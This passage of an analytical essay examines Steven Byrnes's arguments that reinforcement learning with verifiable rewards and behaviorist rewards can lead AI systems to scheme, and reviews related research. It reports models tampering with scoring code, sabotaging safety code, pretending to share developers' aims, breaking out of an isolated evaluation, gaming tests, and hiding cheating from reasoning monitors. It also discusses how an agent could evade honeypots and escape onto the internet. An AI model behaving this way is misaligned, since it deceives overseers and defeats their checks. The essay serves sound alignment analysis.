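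The count in bits also depends heavily on the length of the answer. If the proof has 1,000 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, a model with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of writing any particular proof. Pretraining would get 99.95 per cent of the credit, mostly for spelling, grammar and notation. So a figure like 99 per cent is weak evidence about how much of the reasoning came from people, and weaker evidence about the motives.

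Byrnes's underlying claim is easier to test. He thinks training after pretraining favours some of the patterns a model already has over others, and doesn't build new ones from scratch. He adds that this might stop being true if developers scale up RLVR far enough, and that we should then worry more about deception.

### Many attempts at the same problem

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites three papers that play down what RLVR contributes. One of them, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compares models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR teaches a model something new, the trained model should solve problems that the original can't solve however many times it tries.

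They found the opposite. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during RLVR, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

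An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. RLVR raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

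A model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems in their study. The models solved these problems less than 5 per cent of the time. The original model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

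In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) left out the reward. Their program has the original model write part of an answer, then picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It tends to keep the version to which the model assigns the higher probability, and repeats. This is meant to sample each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The target distribution matches the formula for the best model under RLHF, π₀ × exp(r/β), when the reward r is the logarithm of the original model's probability and β = 1/3.

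They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. It solved 49.6 per cent of a standard set of competition problems with ordinary sampling, 74.8 per cent with the new method, and 78.5 per cent after reinforcement learning on similar problems. The new method recovered 87 per cent of the gain without further training or any check on the answers, but generated almost nine times as much text. Making the model favour more likely tokens, one at a time, recovered about two thirds of the gain. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the new method did slightly better than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

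This is strong evidence that these models already contained most of the competence that RLVR brings out. But the method can only work where the likelier answers are also the better ones. That may be true in competition mathematics, which people have written about at length, but we shouldn't expect it to be true for a project that no one has attempted.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the models. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a direction in the original model's internal activity that makes it take that step. Then they built a hybrid:

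1. The original model writes the answer.
2. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers use its internal activity to identify the kind of step it would take.
3. They push the original model's activity in the matching direction and let it continue.

For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the original and the trained model, although the researchers pushed on only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Pushing in random directions made the answers worse than doing nothing. The hybrid closed only 11 per cent of the gap for models that had learned to reason by copying a stronger model's written reasoning. Copying seems to teach a model new kinds of reasoning step, while reward mostly teaches it when to use the ones it has.

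The explanation is less complete for larger models. On the competition problems, the hybrid closed 95 per cent of the gap for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, but only 50 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. The remaining gap may reflect new ability, or the method may be too crude to capture it.

These results support Byrnes's view of where the abilities come from, but they are less reassuring about behaviour. Pretraining teaches a model how to deceive people as well as how to help them, because people write about both. If reward then teaches the model when to do each, a small amount of reward training could matter a great deal for safety while adding almost nothing to what the model can do.

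### Evidence that reward adds something new

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes Yue and colleagues' measure, which counts right answers even when the reasoning is bad. When the reasoning must also be correct, RLVR improves results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for this problem, but only on a few dozen of the hardest questions.

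The length of training also matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that a short course of reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to format its answers, and that longer training modestly improves its reasoning. But the study found little sign of entirely new solutions. It examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and the original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

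RLVR has trouble going beyond what a model can already do because it learns from a problem only when some attempts succeed. In the usual algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average of 0 and nothing changes. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of producing a success in a group of 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that the problems which most need new reasoning provide no signal, and argues that ordering the training as a curriculum can overcome this.

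*Select and Improve* (2026) illustrates the limit in a controlled experiment on models that had seen worked examples of reasoning forwards, backwards or both. Each strategy suits one type of problem. Through reinforcement learning, the models that had seen only one strategy learned to solve longer problems of the type it suited, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60 per cent for forward reasoning and 50 per cent for backward reasoning. They never discovered the other strategy. The model that had seen both chose between them at random at first, and learned from reward to choose well.

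*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward can nevertheless create new abilities, by making a model more reliable at simple steps until it can chain them together. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing it even once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time. The model can now do a task it almost never completed before, although none of the steps is new to it.

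Byrnes can be right that every step came from human text even if, as his critics argue, models would not have produced the finished performance without reward. The critics' point deserves more weight in the specification problem than Byrnes gives it, because a plan made entirely of familiar steps can still be one that no decent person would carry out.

All these experiments also used fairly small models, and most tested mathematics. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so papers from 2025 may soon become irrelevant.

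### The share of training that uses reward

AI companies seldom say how much of their computing power goes to reinforcement learning, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro, the larger of two language models trained for long tasks such as programming. In each training step, Pro made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens.

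Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 steps of reinforcement learning, which would come to between 81 and 111 billion tokens, less than 0.4 per cent of the pretraining total. Updating the model on those tokens took only 43.5 per cent of the computing used for reinforcement learning, and generating and grading the attempts took the rest. If training on a token takes about the same computing in both stages, reinforcement learning as a whole took roughly 0.6 to 0.9 per cent as much computing as pretraining. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because long texts take more computing per token.

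Yet Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during that training, which means it failed about a third less often. The smaller model, Flash, improved from 48.7 to 65.7. The programming gains also held when the model used its tools through software it had not been trained with, so it had not just learned tricks for one program.

This fits Byrnes's picture of reward as a way to bring out existing abilities with little training. It also shows why a small share of training doesn't guarantee a small effect. Other companies may use a much larger share than Xiaomi.

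Imitation is also becoming less reassuring, because Byrnes's argument that it is safe depends on models imitating people, and some now imitate other models. Xiaomi trained its models on records of agents carrying out tasks before starting reinforcement learning. Many developers also train small models to copy the reasoning of larger ones, and Venhoff and colleagues found that this kind of training adds new kinds of reasoning step. If the larger model learned its habits from reward, the smaller one will copy those habits, including any bad ones.

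### What Byrnes expected RLVR to do

Byrnes divides a language model's behaviour into three kinds: behaviour that is nice and will stay nice, behaviour that looks nice but would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. He thinks pretraining produces far more sincere niceness than false niceness, because people who write nicely on the internet usually aren't planning a betrayal. RLHF then removes most of the unpleasant behaviour, but the two kinds of niceness look the same during training, so their ratio doesn't change.

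He thinks RLVR makes that ratio worse, because it selects whatever succeeds. He describes an "exchange rate" between the competence developers gain and the trustworthiness the model loses. Better training environments could improve the rate, and he expected companies to fix the bugs that had let models succeed by cheating. He didn't know whether developers could ever gain competence this way without making the model less trustworthy.

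When he wrote this, his evidence was mostly a general argument and heavy users' complaints that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones. Outside tests and training experiments provide more systematic evidence.

### Cheating in tests and in training

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, sometimes by tampering with the code that measured its performance. On another set of tasks, it cheated in less than 1 per cent of attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that the models could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, it answered no every time.

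That answer matters for Barnett's argument because the model could tell good behaviour from bad, as he said GPT-4 could, and still cheated. MIRI's researchers had warned that an AI could understand good behaviour without caring about it.

METR was testing o3, not training it, so the cheating earned no reward at the time. Byrnes objects to calling such behaviour "reward hacking" when it has no direct connection to a reward function. The most likely explanation is that o3 had learned during training to treat a score as the goal, but an outsider can't rule out that it learned this from human text.

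Researchers at Anthropic examined that step more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained model, gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it in real environments where they knew the cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with a project on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

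Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had more success with a stranger remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct.

This suggests that imitation was still shaping the model. In human writing, people who cheat when they know it's wrong tend to do other bad things too, and a model that has learned to cheat may take on the rest of that character. Giving the model permission to cheat breaks this association. An agent that had never learned from human text would lack the association, so learning to cheat wouldn't lead to other bad behavior in this way, but it would also have no good character to return to. The study is therefore strong evidence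 that a faulty reward can spoil a language model, but only indirect evidence about brain-like AGI.

The most serious case happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. If METR is right, the agents were investigating the scoring system and ignored limits that their developers had assumed they would respect. That looks much more like the old worries about specification gaming than like a chatbot misunderstanding a request. But we can't tell from this case how much of the motive came from reward, since the agents had also learned from text full of puzzles, tests and break-ins.

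### Ordinary shortcuts

Many of the cheats that turn up in training are much less sinister. Xiaomi often trained its models to repair old versions of public software, using tests to check the repair. Somebody had usually fixed the fault already, and some models looked for the fix. One model, asked to correct a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a later version and read the answer there. Others downloaded the corrected file for an astronomy package or looked up the discussion of a bug in the web framework Django.

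A professional programmer would do the same, and an employer would probably be pleased. It counts as cheating only because the developers wanted the model to practise finding the repair itself. That makes it less alarming than the case of the boat that went in circles while on fire. But the model's human habits led it to the loophole, so imitation doesn't prevent specification gaming even when the imitated behaviour is decent.

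In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it only for passing the tests. The model increasingly hid error messages, relaxed checks on its input and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These changes made the code more likely to pass but harder to maintain.

### How developers repair the rewards

Xiaomi checked its tests extensively to prevent this. To see whether they matched the task, it had one agent make four attempts at each programming problem and another judge the attempts independently. The tests were probably too lenient if they passed an attempt that the judge rejected, and probably too strict if they failed one that it accepted. For tasks with a known solution, the company also ran the tests eight times to check that the results didn't change by chance.

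The company then removed the leaked answers. Engineers deleted later versions of the software, old build files and other traces of the solution, and cut off network access. A "hack agent" searched the cleaned environments for remaining loopholes. It found many that nobody had seen during training, and each round of cleaning exposed more. The company repeated the process until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any environment.

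During training, a language model compared the attempts at many of the programming tasks. If it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer, it set the reward to zero. It also gave more credit to careful solutions than to messy ones that passed the same tests. On some tasks, the reward was a product of three numbers:

reward = test result × quality of the solution × quality of the behaviour

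An attempt that passes the tests (1) with a mediocre solution (0.5) and fairly good working habits (0.8) earns 0.4, while an attempt that fails earns nothing however well the agent behaved.

Xiaomi confirmed cheating in fewer than 2 per cent of attempts throughout the final run, while the models' scores kept rising. In the separate experiment, adding a grader of this kind made changes to the code smaller and more precise. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating without giving up the benefits of reinforcement learning.

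But the 2 per cent includes only the cheating that the grader confirmed. With 25,000 attempts in each step, that could still be hundreds of cases per step, and nobody knows how many others the grader missed.

Undetected cheating can have a large effect on training because the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, cheating successfully on one and failing honestly on the other 15. The average reward is 1/16, so the cheating attempt scores 0.94 above average, and training strongly reinforces it. If 12 of the other attempts had succeeded honestly, it would have scored only 0.19 above average. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

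Catching a cheat doesn't always teach the model not to cheat. If the grader gives the cheating attempt zero reward and the other 15 attempts have also failed, all 16 rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Training discourages the cheating only when some honest attempts succeed. Developers could give a confirmed cheat a negative reward, but that would also strengthen the incentive to cheat in ways the grader can't detect.

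### A returning problem or a set of bugs

One can read this record as the return of reward specification. Developers once again write code that scores behaviour, models exploit gaps in it, and the developers patch them. Even Xiaomi's reward for finding security flaws needed careful wording. A large program may crash in dozens of ways, so the company had to check that the model had triggered the right kind of fault in the right place.

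One can also read it as a list of ordinary bugs. Developers could stop a model from downloading the answer without solving moral philosophy. Most of the bugs were in particular training environments, the developers found them by looking, and the fixes worked well enough to train a better model.

Based on the evidence, I think the first reading describes the work and the second describes how it has gone so far.

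 The specification problem has come back as daily engineering, and trial and error has mostly kept up with it.

That success depends on conditions that Byrnes expects to disappear. Xiaomi could reset every environment after a bad attempt, and its grader could interpret what the model had done. The Hugging Face incident shows that isolation can fail even with existing agents. The grader was a language model that had learned from human text what counts as cheating. Developers of a brain-like AGI could use the same kind of grader, but their agent would have no human habits to guide it where the grader missed something.

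It is also hard to tell whether cheating has increased because models now get more of their competence from reward. Models trained with more reinforcement learning are usually more capable too, and people give them longer tasks and more tools, which create more opportunities to cheat. Confirmed cheating stayed rare throughout Xiaomi's run, but the company was patching its environments at the same time. A fair test would be to train one pretrained model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning in environments with known loopholes, then measure how it behaves on tasks where cheating is possible but earns no reward.

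## Whether a reward function can be written that makes an agent care about people

Xiaomi's grader could withhold reward from a cheating attempt only when it detected the cheating. Byrnes thinks this weakness affects almost every reward function in use, however good the grader is. A programmer may intend to punish lying, but the code can respond only to lies that somebody or something detects, so it penalizes the agent for being caught.

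### A penalty for being caught

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a lie that nobody detects and loses 10 points for a lie that somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, the average reward for lying is:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for an undetected lie, loses 10 for a detected one, and earns 0 for honesty. Lying then earns more on average than honesty whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 11. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 1 in 1,001. But lie detectors also flag some honest statements. If the detector flags one in 1,000, an honest agent loses an average of 1 point per statement and does best by saying nothing.

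The threshold applies separately to each kind of lie the agent can distinguish. Suppose supervisors catch half of its clumsy lies and one in 100 of its careful ones. Clumsy lies then earn −4.5 on average and careful lies earn 0.89. An agent that tells both kinds equally often and can't distinguish them will learn that lying earns about −1.8 on average, and will stop lying. With the same reward function, a more perceptive successor that can distinguish them will learn to avoid clumsy lies and keep telling careful ones.

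Byrnes develops this argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), a shorter version of his *Self-dialogue* from the same year. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. The name comes from behaviourism, a school of psychology that ignored thoughts and feelings. Game scores are behaviorist, and so are the reward models in RLHF, whose only input is the text a chatbot produces. Byrnes argues that all such reward functions will eventually produce an AGI that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm.

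He begins with small violations. An agent can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and nobody will catch every breach. It might fail to mention something barely worth mentioning and still get its reward. Its training then rewards rule-following most of the time, but always rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", so the agent should end up with the second motive.

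Byrnes expects that motive to spread to much larger violations. He compares the agent to a small boy who enjoys being at the top of a climbing frame and says he would like to go to space. His parents can easily stop him from going, but they can hardly stop him from wanting to. For an AGI in a laboratory, the equivalent of space is getting a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any aim. If the AGI wanted to write a great scientific paper, its copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. If its developers asked whether it would do this, it would say no.

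Byrnes's claim is about what the AGI wants, so he would still call it a schemer if it never found a safe opportunity to act on those wants. Years of good behaviour would therefore do little to refute him. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

*Physics of RL* offers one reason a general motive might beat a collection of narrow habits. In its toy mathematical model, more varied training makes the agent more likely to start reasoning about how to get reward, even if such reasoning is very rare at first. Suppose the odds of this reasoning winning out over task-specific habits start at one in a million, and each new type of task doubles them because the old habits don't transfer. After 20 types of task, the odds are about even. But an agent can think about its reward without plotting an escape,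 so this supports only part of Byrnes's story.

### Whether better supervision would be enough

Byrnes answers eight objections in the essay. One is that developers could set honeypots, traps that look like safe opportunities to escape, and punish the AI whenever it takes the bait. He recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they would remove the desire to escape. If guards catch a prisoner several times and punish him harshly, he still wants to be free, and he will walk out when a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. Byrnes also observes that someone who buys a bad scone learns to choose more carefully but still likes good scones.

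These examples show that punishment can teach skill instead of values. But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and the customer already liked scones. Developers who began punishing violations before the agent had come to like them would be in a better position than the guards. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on his earlier claim that small, undetected violations will already have led the agent to like them.

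Another objection is that learning algorithms tend to prefer simple patterns, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes replies that MuZero can learn that it is bad to touch the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. This is convincing as long as the agent has evidence for the exception. Simplicity would matter more if supervisors were so good that the agent had hardly ever got away with breaking the rules.

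Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has suggested using a reward function that gets smarter along with the agent. AI assistants could do this by helping people spot subtle deception. Byrnes concedes that such assistants might keep a comparably powerful agent from going very far wrong. He still thinks that they would miss something and that the agent would learn to value not getting caught.

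A commenter replied that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The arithmetic supports this. If supervisors miss 2 per cent of lies at random, lying earns 1 − 11 × 0.98 = −9.78 on average, and the agent has no safe kind of lie to discover. It can learn to lie profitably only if it can predict which lies they will miss. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the agent understanding its supervisors' blind spots, which is plausible if it has become more capable than they are but much less plausible if it hasn't.

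Byrnes points out that the assistants could be schemers themselves. The commenter answered that one could start with trustworthy people and have each generation of assistants help train the next, but added that this could go wrong in many ways.

Years of RLHF have not produced chatbots that want to launch coups, which also seems to count against Byrnes. He answers that RLHF contributes little to a chatbot's abilities and is used to judge short pieces of work. He is less dismissive of RLVR, and extends his argument to any future language model that gets most of its competence from reward. His reply is consistent, but it also means that the good behaviour of most current models is weak evidence for or against his argument.

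### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, the DeepMind method that Byrnes considers too limiting, rewards each step only for its immediate results and the overseer's approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, an action gets no credit for later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this in several small environments. In one, an agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and a camera was supposed to stop it after that. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then push in more than one. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so training gave the MONA agent no incentive to do it. In another test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program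 itself. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were too easy, which MONA prevented.

These results show that the method can stop a scheme the overseer doesn't understand, provided the scheme takes more than one step. They don't show what MONA would do to an agent that already had plans of its own. Byrnes worries that a system might acquire long-term desires by accident even though its training rewarded only short-term ones.

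A commenter thought ordinary training offers some of the same protection. Each reward covers actions over a limited period, so training shouldn't reinforce a plot that succeeds only years later. Byrnes replied that his ten-year-old is pursuing a 30-year career plan. People judge a plan by whether its imagined consequences seem good, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to do the same, however short its training episodes were. Another commenter expected the episodes to get longer anyway, perhaps to a year or ten years, because much valuable work is hard to divide into short tasks.

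### A reward that responds to thoughts

Byrnes looks to people for an alternative. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want her to notice. Most people, though, follow some rules when nobody is watching and feel proud of it. To explain the difference, he proposes that part of the human reward function responds to what a person is thinking.

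*Social drives 1* (2025) introduces the idea using a spider as an example. As with the mouse and the bird of prey, genes can build a crude detector for a big spider in view and attach a penalty to it, but they can't build a detector for the learned belief that a spider is hiding nearby.

Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −5. The critic may at first give a hidden spider a value of −5 too, since the two situations are similar. But if no penalty arrives while the spider is out of sight, and each experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, the value will be only about −0.6 after 20 experiences, and the agent will have learned that it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

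According to Byrnes, the brain avoids this because its learned predictors, the Thought Assessors, are part of the reward function. A Thought Assessor that has learned to recognize thoughts of spiders can trigger the penalty even when the spider is hidden. The negative reward is then real, so the critic's estimate doesn't need to change.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* applies the same idea to other people. Suppose Alice sees her friend Zoe, who looks upset:

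1. The innate detectors, or a learned predictor if Alice only imagines Zoe, turn on the signal for thinking of another person.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes Alice's brain ignore sensations from her own body. Any feeling that comes to mind at that moment is one that she associates with Zoe.
3. Another predictor, which has learned from Alice's own pleasure and displeasure, detects displeasure. Because the signal for a person is on, the innate circuit treats this displeasure as Zoe's.
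4. The circuit converts it into a reward for Alice, which depends on whether Zoe counts as a friend or an enemy and on how important she seems.

A simplified formula for the last step is:

reward = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent feeling

If Zoe is a friend (+1) with an importance of 2 and her distress is −3, Alice gets a reward of −6. If Zoe is an enemy (−1), the same distress gives Alice +6. Byrnes believes this one circuit produces both compassion and spite. Anyone who copied it into an AGI would have to make sure the AGI never classified people as enemies.

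The cells that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies are hypothetical. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He admits that a simpler mechanism might explain why rats help each other, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

Byrnes calls this part of the reward function "Sympathy Reward". In *Social drives 2* (2025), he traces the desire for approval to the same circuit. The circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with Alice, and that person is usually thinking about her, so she learns to want people to feel good about her in particular. Imagined people also trigger the circuit, so she can get a little reward at any time by picturing how she would look to someone she admires. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and he identifies the resulting feeling as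 pride.

This would explain how people carry out long plans without becoming ruthless. Someone saving for three months to buy a car enjoys the plan from the start, because being a person who saves already feels good. A plan that their friends would find shameful feels bad from the first step, whatever it would achieve.

Beren Millidge, who led the work on separate values for salt and sugar, has argued that empathy needs no special circuit. He thinks it arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, because another person's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He argues that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that look alike, such as tofu and feta, so he expects empathy that arose this way to fade, as the hidden spider's value did.

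A study suggests that such feelings can last longer than Byrnes implies. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college reports that participants came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards, and that the effect persisted after the rewards stopped. But on Byrnes's account, people already have innate social drives, which could have kept the feeling going.

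### Omega and the aliens

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being, Omega, offers Byrnes a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will annoy an intelligent alien who is too far away ever to affect him, and 100,000 people will be spared HIV. Nobody will ever know. Byrnes says he would press it. Omega returns each day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse, and Byrnes refuses to press it.

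An AGI with a behaviorist reward also gets a series of chances to do harm without being caught. Byrnes expects it to accept worse and worse ones, because each success makes it more eager for the next. He says his own choices do have consequences for him, though they appear to have none, because thinking about the aliens' suffering gives him an immediate negative reward, just as stubbing his toe would. The AGI gets no such penalty, since its reward function can't detect hidden harm.

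Byrnes proposes that the predictor for people learns only when innate detectors signal that somebody is really there. At other times it still responds to his thoughts, but its learning rate is zero, so thinking about absent people can't teach it that they don't count. This would explain why he doesn't gradually learn that distant aliens don't matter, even though none ever appears in front of him. The proposal is one case of his broader idea of blocking some changes to an agent's desires while allowing others.

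The story makes the proposed mechanism easier to understand, but it is weak evidence that people have it. Destroying a planet for a drink is an unusually easy offer to refuse, and people often accept smaller benefits at the expense of strangers they never meet. Byrnes also imagines faceless aliens that communicate by gurgling. His concern for them would have to come from a predictor that had learned only from humans and perhaps some animals. The predictor might generalize that well in him but not in an AGI.

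### How sympathy and approval go wrong

Sympathy makes it unpleasant for Alice to think about her friend Zoe's suffering. She can end the unpleasantness by helping Zoe or by looking away, and an agent that only wants relief will look away if that takes less effort. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists other ways to get the same relief. Alice can start to see Zoe as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or she can persuade herself that Zoe is fine. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away, and thinks they pay attention partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate.

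An AGI with sympathy alone might therefore learn not to think about people. That would be specification gaming too, but inside the agent's mind. Sympathy could also lead it to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks. Byrnes says sympathy pushes humans towards such things too, but that their wish for approval usually stops them.

Wanting approval causes its own problems, including flattery, lying and competition for credit. The agent's behaviour also depends on whose approval it wants. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore the norms of 40-year-olds. An AGI that mainly admired other AIs could take sincere pride in behaviour that people found appalling.

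One reader of the essay on scheming pointed out that an imperfect reward for thoughts has the same basic flaw as a penalty for lying. The agent can learn to produce whatever internal signs the reward function detects. Byrnes partly agreed. He considers rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts necessary for a safe reinforcement learner but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example, is such a reward because it depends on what the agent knows and expects, and he thinks it makes an AGI more dangerous.

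Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran into this problem with a language model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they trained the model on programming tasks where it could cheat. A second model read its written reasoning and penalized it for planning to cheat. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated but no longer mentioned it. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, so it is easier to fake than the internal signals Byrnes has in mind. But in both cases, an agent gets more reward if it has thoughts that the reward function fails to detect.

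A related method had more encouraging results. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly internally. They then asked the models where to send a burglar who was looking for something valuable. The smallest model's share of deceptive answers fell from about 74 to 17 per cent. This suggests that training on a model's internal activity can change its behaviour, but it is little evidence of concern for others, since the honest answer helps the burglar.

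### What rewards can express and guarantee

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning normally assumes reward functions of this kind.

Fairness provides a simple example. An agent treats two patients with the same illness, one after the other, and can give each of them drug A or drug B. It may choose either drug, but it must treat both patients alike. Write AB for the total reward when the first patient gets A and the second gets B. Since the reward for each patient can't depend on what the other one got:

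AA + BB = AB + BA

If both fair choices give the highest possible total reward, M, the totals for the two unfair choices must add up to 2M. Neither total can exceed M, so both equal M, and the agent has no reason to be fair.

The programmer can fix this by adding a record of the first choice to the state. Much of what people care about also depends on how something came about. Byrnes gives the example of wanting people to remain in control. A reward based only on the final outcome would not penalize an AI for seizing power and giving it back later. So the theorem is a good reason to give the reward function more information, perhaps including the agent's intentions, but it doesn't show that kindness is impossible to specify.

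In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study rewards that are nearly right. They call a substitute reward unhackable if an agent can never raise its expected score on the substitute while lowering it on the true reward. If agents may choose their actions at random with any probabilities, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected score.

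To see why, suppose that three actions have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and that the substitute reward function gives them 0, 2 and 3. The substitute ranks the actions correctly. But an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the worst action and the best one earns 1.5 on average under either function. If it switches to the middle action, its substitute reward rises to 2 and its true reward falls to 1.

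This rules out a guarantee that an agent always does better when it earns more of an imperfect reward. Maximizing the substitute can still lead to the best action, as it does in this example. Skalse and colleagues also proved that useful unhackable substitutes exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

If no written reward is likely to be exactly right, the agent could treat it as evidence about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this *Inverse Reward Design*. The agent applies Bayes' rule:

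P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The middle term is the probability that the designer would have written this reward, given what they really wanted and the environment they had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and later sends it somewhere with lava. The written reward doesn't penalize lava, but the designer never had to think about it, so the robot can't conclude that lava is safe. If the robot plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, it will go around the lava.

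A commenter on Byrnes's scheming essay suggested a similar rule, which subtracts five standard deviations from the estimated reward of every plan. If a new plan has an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, it scores 10 − 15 = −5. A familiar plan with an estimate of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1.5, so the agent prefers it. But if a small, safe experiment reduces the new plan's standard deviation to 1, its score rises to 5 and the agent can go ahead with it. This is a good answer to Byrnes's complaint that penalizing unfamiliar plans would prevent an AGI from having new ideas.

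Both methods need the agent to know what it is unsure about. If it were confident in a slightly wrong idea of human welfare, caution wouldn't help. Byrnes has a related doubt about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Programmers would first have to find a person, and what that person wants, in the AGI's unlabelled world model.

### Whether one number can be safe

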